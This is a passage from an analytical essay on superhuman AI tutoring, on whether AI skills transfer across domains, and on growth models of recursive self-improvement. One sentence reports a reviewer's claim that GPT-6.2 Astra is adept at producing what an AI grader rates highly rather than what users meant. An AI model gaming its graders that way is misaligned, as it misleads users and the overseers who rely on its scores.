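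A second generation of programs, based on neural networks, appeared in the late 2010s. The best known is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that it had made him a very different player in style. The new programs were stronger than the earlier ones, which were already superhuman, but by 2021, when the data end, they had not significantly improved the best players' decisions. The data cover only a few years of the newer programs, so a slow effect might not show up yet.

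Chess also gives a rough idea of how much sooner a gifted pupil can reach a fixed standard. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and nobody younger did so until 1991. By 2021 the record had fallen to 12 years and 4 months. If both record-holders started at five, the time needed fell by about 30%, from about ten and a half years to a little over seven. Not all of that can be credited to the programs, because the internet also gave children opponents, coaching and databases of games.

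### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players who study with a program choose which positions to analyze, so they may never find ideas they wouldn't think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas inside AlphaZero and teach them to players directly (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. To find the weights, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one that it had considered but rated lower. They then looked for a list with as few non-zero weights as possible that satisfied

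*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ stands for the numbers in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those in the other. In other words, the concept had to be something that AlphaZero's plan increased. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

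1. **Teachable.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **New.** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

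Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain. Many of the other 983 were never useful ideas, so their removal doesn't mean that people can't learn them.

After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student programs did as well on new positions of the same kind as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. Well-chosen examples had replaced an enormous amount of practice, and advocates of superhuman teaching could fairly cite this as evidence. But each student was an earlier version of its teacher, and the researchers could adjust its internal numbers directly, neither of which is true of human students.

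The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in each of a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They got no verbal explanation, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
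| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, luck would produce a difference this large only about once in 50 tries. But the puzzles weren't independent, because several tested the same concept on the same player. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

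The experiment had no control group that did the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to expect a strange-looking move, though they doubt that world champions need much reminding to look for one. They also didn't test the players again weeks later or check whether the lessons helped them win games. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that the best human players can pick up some of a machine's ideas from a few examples, but it can't show how many such ideas they could learn or how much stronger these would make them.

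In one of the puzzles, for example, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in front of his king. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten a knight, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without it, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but it is much harder to see that this weakness justifies giving up a queen.

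### The distance that remains

Better human play has barely narrowed the gap in results. Beheim reports that no human Go player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The formula used earlier for Carlsen and Stockfish gives a human rated 3,900 an expected score of 0.06% against AlphaGo Zero, or about one win in 1,600 games. If studying with AI raised the best player's rating by 100 points, a large gain for someone already at the top, he could expect about one win in 900. Both figures are rough, like Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish.

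Human Elo ratings don't measure how much of the gap with programs players have closed. Elo rates players relative to their opponents, so if all professionals improve together, their ratings stay the same. The move-by-move studies are therefore more informative about learning.

Human players may remain so far behind the programs because the programs can't explain their moves, because the programs' knowledge can't be condensed into anything a person can learn, or because the moves require more calculation than a person can do. A superintelligent teacher would help more with some of these problems than with others.

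A lack of explanation is the easiest problem to fix. Go professionals improved once they could see a program's reasoning, even though it consisted only of numbers and sequences of moves. Current methods of interpreting AI systems may not add much. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short post, tested whether these methods help people work with AI and concluded that they "aren't very useful". But a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than any human coach at explaining why a move works and why the pupil's own choice doesn't. Schut and colleagues suggest a simpler step in the same direction, letting grandmasters play their preferred moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies.

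Some of what a program knows can be put in human terms. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Programs can also make new discoveries that are simple enough for people to learn. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in a top Go program, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used one of those weaknesses to beat the top program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

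Other knowledge may be impossible to state briefly. Schut and colleagues found it hard to label AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them. If the value of a move depends on hundreds of small features of the position, any rule short enough to remember will often be wrong. A superintelligence might find better rules than anyone has so far, but where no short, reliable rule exists, a pupil would have to learn from examples, as chess masters do. A good teacher could choose the examples, but absorbing thousands of them would still take years.

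People would still need to calculate, however good their teacher was. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to examine that many. Programs like AlphaZero examine far fewer, but they still depend heavily on looking ahead. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 when it chose moves without search, well below the best humans, and at 5,185 with search. Later networks play much better without search, so the division between judgement and calculation isn't fixed. But on these figures, a player who absorbed all of that network's judgement would still have to gain another 2,130 points by calculating to match the full program.

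The grandmasters' mistakes suggest the same thing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Schut and colleagues describe players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another. They had the right idea but misjudged where it led. A teacher could train them to pick better lines to examine, so that they needed to examine fewer, but they would still have to calculate those lines themselves during a game.

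Introductory mechanics needs very little calculation of this kind, so the adult learning physics would hardly face the limit that would hold back a Go professional with a perfect teacher. He also has far more left to learn than a world champion, so he might gain more from a superhuman teacher than these players have. But studies of players who have already practised for most of their lives can't measure how much less a beginner would need to practise with a better teacher.

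## Do the skills of current AI systems transfer across domains?

AlphaZero learned Go and chess by the same method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so practice at one did not improve play at the other. A modern language model is a single network that writes software, drafts contracts and tutors pupils in mathematics. If its skill in one field helps it in another, gains from recursive self-improvement could spread beyond AI research to physics and teaching.

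Hanson thinks ability is mostly accumulated knowledge, and Chollet ties it to training and experience. If they are right, models should improve where developers have supplied data and practice, and do badly at a new kind of task until trained for it. If Yudkowsky is right, a better model should be better at nearly everything, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Both sides would expect rising scores on well-known tests, because developers prepare models for them. Unfamiliar tests are more informative, and so are experiments that train a model in one field and test it in another.

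### Why test scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects AI test results, checked whether 15 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found positive correlations in all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks.

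Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, finds that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models accounts for about half of the variation. Human results are similar. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* reports that people's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

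Evidence from humans should make those who argue that AI skills transfer across domains cautious. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern known as the general factor, yet practising one skill, as in chess lessons, does little to improve others.

In AI models, the factor may reflect differences in release date rather than a shared ability. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary in a similar way, because older children are taller and know more words. Suppose developers train ten unrelated skills separately, and each kind of training adds ten points a year to its own test. Across models from different years, scores on the ten tests would be almost perfectly correlated, even though training one skill had not improved any other. Epoch AI acknowledges that widely spaced release dates inflate its correlations. For the analysis of Gemini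 3's era, it also filled in missing scores using those of models with similar results, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI calls the two possible explanations "deep", meaning that one underlying ability drives every score, and "contingent", meaning that developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. A second, much smaller pattern in the scores, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic's Claude models did better at multi-step computer tasks than their overall level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on software tasks of this kind, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything. However, the pattern was only on the edge of statistical significance.

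The leading models of late 2026 are uneven too. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* reports that Google's model led an index of nine tests with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 was better at programming, and models from three other companies were better at knowledge work. This is consistent with the common factor, because any of these models would easily beat a 2023 model at all of those tasks.

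### How common training data can imitate transfer

A language model that knows both law and medicine has, in effect, studied both, because its developers trained it on an enormous collection of text that covers both subjects. If a new model scores higher in both, it may have become a better reasoner, or its developers may have added more legal and medical text, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

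A test designed to be unfamiliar to AI systems can become familiar to them. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The designers keep the official test puzzles secret. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as plain numbers, named the right colours for them in its reasoning, even though its prompt had not said, for example, that 3 meant green. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

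Developers can train a model for secret puzzles without seeing them. The model can generate millions of similar puzzles, attempt them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. When it then solves a secret puzzle, it appears to have transferred a general skill to a new problem, though it may have practised on thousands of very similar ones. This matters for forecasting because the method works only in fields where someone can produce practice problems and check the answers.

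### Games without instructions

The foundation built its third test, ARC-AGI-3, to make such preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games on a coloured grid, 110 of which are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning before they can win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

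The score rewards learning from little experience. If a good human player needs *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns roughly

(*h*/*a*)²

of the credit for that level. Twice as many moves as the human baseline earns 25%, and five times as many earns 4%, at which point the test stops the attempt. In a game with five levels, the easy first level is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

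When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by completing only the first level of every game, using three to four times as many moves as a person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Such models could already write professional software, so their failure at simple games looked like good evidence for Hanson's and Chollet's views.

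That changed on 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the same standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model and date | Games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Private | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Private | 7.8% | – |
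| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record objects, rules and plans. With the memory features and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after AI could solve the games. That prediction, which is close to the core of Chollet's view, failed within six months.

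Outsiders don't know what Astra practised on, and OpenAI had five months with the public games. Training on many kinds of invented puzzle games might have produced the same result. In that case, the skill would still have transferred to private games that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but from other puzzle games, which are much more similar to them than mathematics or law. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

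### What the 99.9% adds

A harness is the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it chose to write and a limited record of the game. OpenAI's system keeps the reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. The rules of the game are the same in both.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. With the standard harness, the model had to work out the game almost from scratch on every turn. The two memory settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games, so the claim that people can solve all of them doesn't mean a typical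 person does.

For Astra, memory mattered more than extended reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, but 62.7% in the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

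Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. That seems too strong, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products and they contain no hints about the games. The foundation had already tested harnesses that do contain human strategy, hiring researchers to build them around three public games and then trying them on others. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another. The human strategy helped only in games it happened to fit, while Astra with its memory intact did well in almost every game.

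The harness is a bigger problem for the comparison between March and September. The standard version partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself. Opus 4.6 might have scored well above 0.5% if it had kept its reasoning, so the rise to 62.7% probably overstates how much better models became at learning unfamiliar rules in those six months.

### Training in one field and testing in another

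Experiments that control a model's training partly avoid confusing shared ability with shared data. Several have used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that excelled at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields.

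The researchers then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general skills. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject, and a failure to transfer under one method is little evidence that another will fail.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) covered more fields. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when they practised on problems from other fields. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables, they needed practice problems of that same kind. This difference matched the models' original training text, which contained plenty of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three.

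One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in earlier training. Practising mathematics might teach it to check its steps, and checking helps in science because the earlier training included a lot of science. It would help less in a field that the training barely covered. This is still transfer, but it depends on earlier training in both fields. The two studies used models much smaller than Astra, so they can't show whether transfer increases with capability, as Yudkowsky would expect.

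### Tasks without an exact answer

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. A program can provide that feedback in seconds by checking a proof or running a piece of software, but no program can do the same for a negotiation or a good explanation. Ord similarly suggests that even with unlimited computing power, progress may level off where nobody can verify answers.

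A physics tutor easily meets the condition about knowledge, but it takes a long time to find out whether students retained a lesson. A model could therefore become superb at solving mechanics problems by practicing on ones with exact answers, while its teaching improved much more slowly.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, seems to show the same split. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one reviewer's judgement of early reactions rather than a measurement, but OpenAI's chief executive also said the new models needed more work to be pleasant to use.

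Results on professional tasks are better than we would expect if a strict version of the argument were true. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the new model passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on projects in consulting, finance and design. Legal work has no single right answer, but each assignment came with detailed requirements that a grader could check one by one. Developers can apparently make part of a vague task checkable in this way. Somebody still has to write the requirements for every field, so these results fit Hanson's account quite well.

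Models may also be unreliable on questions whose answers are easy to check. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary questions, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google made the test because models that excel at difficult mathematics may not answer such questions correctly every time, though it says the models had improved significantly over the previous six months.

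### What an unlimited time horizon would mean

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes successfully half the time. METR's estimates rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Even a model with an unlimited time horizon would not necessarily be able to do everything a person can.

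Ord explains why that doesn't follow. The horizon is like the average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity when accuracy merely reaches 100%. In a simplified model, an AI has the same chance *f* of ruining a task in each hour of the task. It completes a task of *t* hours with probability (1 − *f*)^*t*, so its horizon is the value of *t* that makes this probability one half.

| Chance of failure per hour | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
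|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 hours | 90% |
| 1% | 69 hours | 99% |
| 0.1% | 693 hours | 99.9% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

Between the last two rows, the horizon goes from about 17 working weeks to infinity, but performance on a one-hour task improves by a tenth of a percentage point.

An unlimited horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task METR uses, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. METR doesn't test whether a model can keep learning from experience, learn from as few examples as a person needs, or be original, so a model with an unlimited horizon might still lack these abilities. Another AI system could also be far more capable at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with less computing power. METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, so it can't reliably measure horizons beyond that.

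The horizon is good evidence that models make fewer mistakes over long stretches of work they know how to do, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that writes software for a week without error could learn to run a hospital ward.

### Which prediction fits better

For professional skills, the evidence up to December 2026 fits the field-by-field prediction better. Models are strongest where they have both plenty of text and exact feedback, and transfer was patchy in the controlled experiments. Developers also spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if skills transferred automatically from other fields. Epoch AI cautions that this spending isn't proof, because practice in one industry might help in many others.

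The pace isn't Hugh-Jones's "slow grind", though. Companies can train one model in many fields at once, and Epoch AI doubts that the number of fields has any limit in principle. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is also a serious problem for the view that AI can't learn unfamiliar things efficiently. Unless Astra had practised on very similar games, the result fits Yudkowsky's prediction much better.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether scores on it rise with scores on all the others. Outsiders can't do this reliably because they don't know what was in the training data. A company that controls the data could run a cleaner experiment with two copies of the same model. It would give one copy a great deal of reinforcement learning in mathematics and software, and train the other on ordinary text for the same amount of computing time. It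 would then train both in a field absent from their earlier data, perhaps an invented profession with its own rules and records, and count how many practice tasks each needed to reach a fixed standard.

Suppose the copy trained on ordinary text needed 10,000 tasks. If the other copy needed 9,000, Hanson and Chollet would be largely right about transfer, and if it needed 500, Yudkowsky would be. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the reduction in tasks grows with ability. Training one copy in AI research and then training both to teach would come closest to the physics lesson, but each practice task would need a real pupil and a test some weeks later.

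## Does self-improvement compound or stall?

The gains from recursive self-improvement would spread more widely if skills transfer well. The size and speed of those gains depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Yudkowsky expected it to become easier and Caplan expected it to become harder, but neither had data on AI systems that help build other AI systems. Economists have since modeled the disagreement mathematically, and by late 2026 they had some measurements to use in their models.

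### The growth equation

Let *A* be some measure of how capable AI systems are, and suppose that their rate of improvement depends only on how capable they already are. The standard model is then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*,

where *t* is time, in units that keep the equation simple. When *A* doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^*r*. With *r* = 1 it doubles too, so *A* grows by a constant percentage, like money at compound interest. With *r* = 0.5 it rises by only 41%, so each doubling of *A* takes 41% longer than the one before. With *r* = 1.5 it nearly triples, and each doubling takes 29% less time. Starting from *A* = 1, the three cases soon look very different:

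| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The last column follows the formula *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)². Its doublings take 0.59 units of time, then 0.41, then 0.29 and so on. These times add up to 2, so *A* becomes infinite at *t* = 2, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Yudkowsky's 1996 series of two years, one year, six months and so on also has a finite sum. Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers usually assume that the equation will stop fitting before that point, though perhaps only after *A* has risen by many orders of magnitude.

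In the *r* = 0.5 column, *A* grows as (1 + *t*/2)², so it never levels off. It reaches a million at time 1,998, compared with time 1.998 in the *r* = 1.5 column. Diminishing returns of this kind greatly slow progress but don't stop it. For progress to level off, as in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, there must be a ceiling, which the equation doesn't include.

### What *r* stands for

Many recent models derive *r* from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It has two sources of drag:

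- **Duplicated effort.** Researchers who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work. Doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1.
- **Ideas that get harder to find.** People make the easy discoveries early. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Jones thought that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too. AI researchers could multiply much faster. If *A* measures efficiency, meaning how much research a given stock of computers can do, then doubling *A* doubles the research workforce. Ord shows that the exponent in the growth equation is then

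*r* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, because the bigger workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas. Suppose λ is 0.7, so doubling the workforce speeds up progress by 62%. If β is 0.4, harder ideas reduce that speed by 24%, so the percentage growth rate rises by 23% with each doubling of *A*, and *r* is 1.3. If β is 1, harder ideas cut the speed in half, so the growth rate falls by 19% with each doubling, and *r* is 0.7.

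This version of the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour. The AI researchers remain about as good as human ones and only become more numerous or faster, so even an infinite *A* would not establish quality superintelligence. Ord treats this version as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### How long each round takes

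The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord argues that the length of each round, called the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose that the first round takes 12 months and that every round doubles *A*, starting from 1. The table compares rounds that always take 12 months with rounds that take half as long each time:

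| Rounds completed | *A* | Date with fixed rounds | Date with halving rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 | 36 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 17 hours before month 24 ends |
| 20 | About 1 million | 20 years | 1 minute before month 24 ends |

The halving rounds take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which adds up to 24, so *A* would pass every level within two years. With fixed rounds, it would have reached only 4 by then.

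Bigger gains per round can't make up for this difference. If each 12-month round squared *A* instead of doubling it, and *A* started at 2, it would reach 65,536 after four years and more than four billion after five. That is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* would never become infinite, because only a finite number of rounds finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. But if each round took half as long as the one before, *A* would pass every level within 24 months, even with a gain of only 1 per round.

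For a singularity to occur, the rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If each round took 12 months divided by its number (12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on), the first ten would take nearly three years and the first thousand about seven and a half. The total time would keep growing without limit, so there would be no singularity even though the rounds would become arbitrarily short.

Growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity in continuous models too. Ord gives the example of *A* AI researchers who each contribute in proportion to the logarithm of *A* because they learn a little from one another. Starting from *A* = 2, with time again in convenient units, *A* passes a million shortly before time 3 but remains finite at every later time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite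 knowledge. Such cases occupy a narrow band between exponential growth and a singularity in continuous models, but they become the normal form of very fast growth once the model includes a generation time that can't shrink to zero.

A generation time of zero seems out of reach. In the example, the tenth round would have to take 17 hours and the twentieth a minute. Real rounds can be that short when an AI system rewrites the software that manages its own work. But this changes only a small part of the system, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

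### Phases that end in a plateau

If generation time has a minimum and *A* has a ceiling, Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases:

1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. *A* grows exponentially again, but at a machine's pace.
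4. *A* approaches its ceiling and levels off.

If each round doubled *A* and the rounds shortened from 12 months to one, *A* would go from doubling each year to growing 4,096-fold each year. Hanson thought a future economy might double about that fast, once a month. People would have very little time to respond, even though this wouldn't be a singularity. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

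The third phase depends on every round improving *A* by the same proportion. If improvements shrink once the easy ones are gone, the fast exponential phase may be short or may not happen at all. The phases show how the parts of an explosion could fit together, but estimating the dates and heights requires data.

### More automated tasks and more efficient labour

Jones's equation measures all research labour in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

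His own model, published in October, divides AI research into many tasks, all of which somebody has to do. It holds the number of human researchers and the stock of computers fixed, and asks whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. AI would have to improve in two ways at once:

- **It must do a larger share of the tasks.** Otherwise the people who do the rest become a bottleneck. If AI could do half of the tasks, then on Tadepalli's central assumptions even unlimited AI labour would increase research capacity only about sixfold. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold.
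- **It must do more work per unit of computing power.** Otherwise developers just spread the same computers over more tasks. The workforce doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, which is the number of times a quantity doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. One return is for efficiency, and the other is for the limit that the remaining human tasks impose. An explosion needs both returns to be above 1. The efficiency return is not the same as *r*, but in the simpler model it equals λ/β, so it passes 1 exactly when *r* does.

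| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on the share of tasks automated | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations drew every uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. He is more confident in the result that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

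The efficiency estimate compares two growth rates. Each year, staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5. These rates are so close that a small error in either could move the return to the other side of 1. The errors may be larger than that, because Tadepalli averaged four published rates of efficiency progress that differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest rate alone would give a return of about 0.1, and the highest about 1.4. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an intelligence explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

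The estimate of 3.45 for automation is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. But only 15 of those test tasks took people longer than four hours, and METR chose them partly because a computer can score them. Deciding which research project to pursue is a different kind of task, and people may keep doing it for longer than its length suggests.

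### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, and he names experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A company with a million AI researchers might have a million proposals but only enough computers to test a few hundred.

His appendix gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Counting the computing power for experiments as part of research effort raises the growth in effort from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. With the same efficiency progress, the return then falls from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion. Tadepalli includes this faster growth in his range but not in his central estimate. He also cites a study with two contradictory answers to whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They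 can do so easily if the calculation includes all research computing, but not at all if it includes only the largest experiments.

Other omissions could make an explosion likelier. An AI system with better judgement than any human researcher might choose far better experiments, but the model counts that only as extra efficiency. The model also leaves out growth in the stock of computers, which wouldn't stay fixed for long. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Feedback through chips and money is slower than feedback through software, but it could keep growth accelerating where software alone would not.

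Tadepalli's equations are also continuous. Every explosion in his model is a singularity, and Ord's argument implies that a minimum generation time would remove it. Growth could still accelerate for a long time before generations became as short as that minimum.

Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists treat the same feedback more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of them summarise the results in a July note for METR (2026), where they consider the link between better AI and faster progress in algorithms the most uncertain part. An acceleration could stall because data, computing power or experiments run short, or because AI becomes good at research and development without improving elsewhere. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates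 as very loose and a first draft.

### Measured effects on AI research

Early measurements gave little evidence that AI speeds up the people who use it. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a February update from METR (2026). METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but its later data are too weak to show how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

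People's own estimates are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how much such estimates had differed from past measurements.

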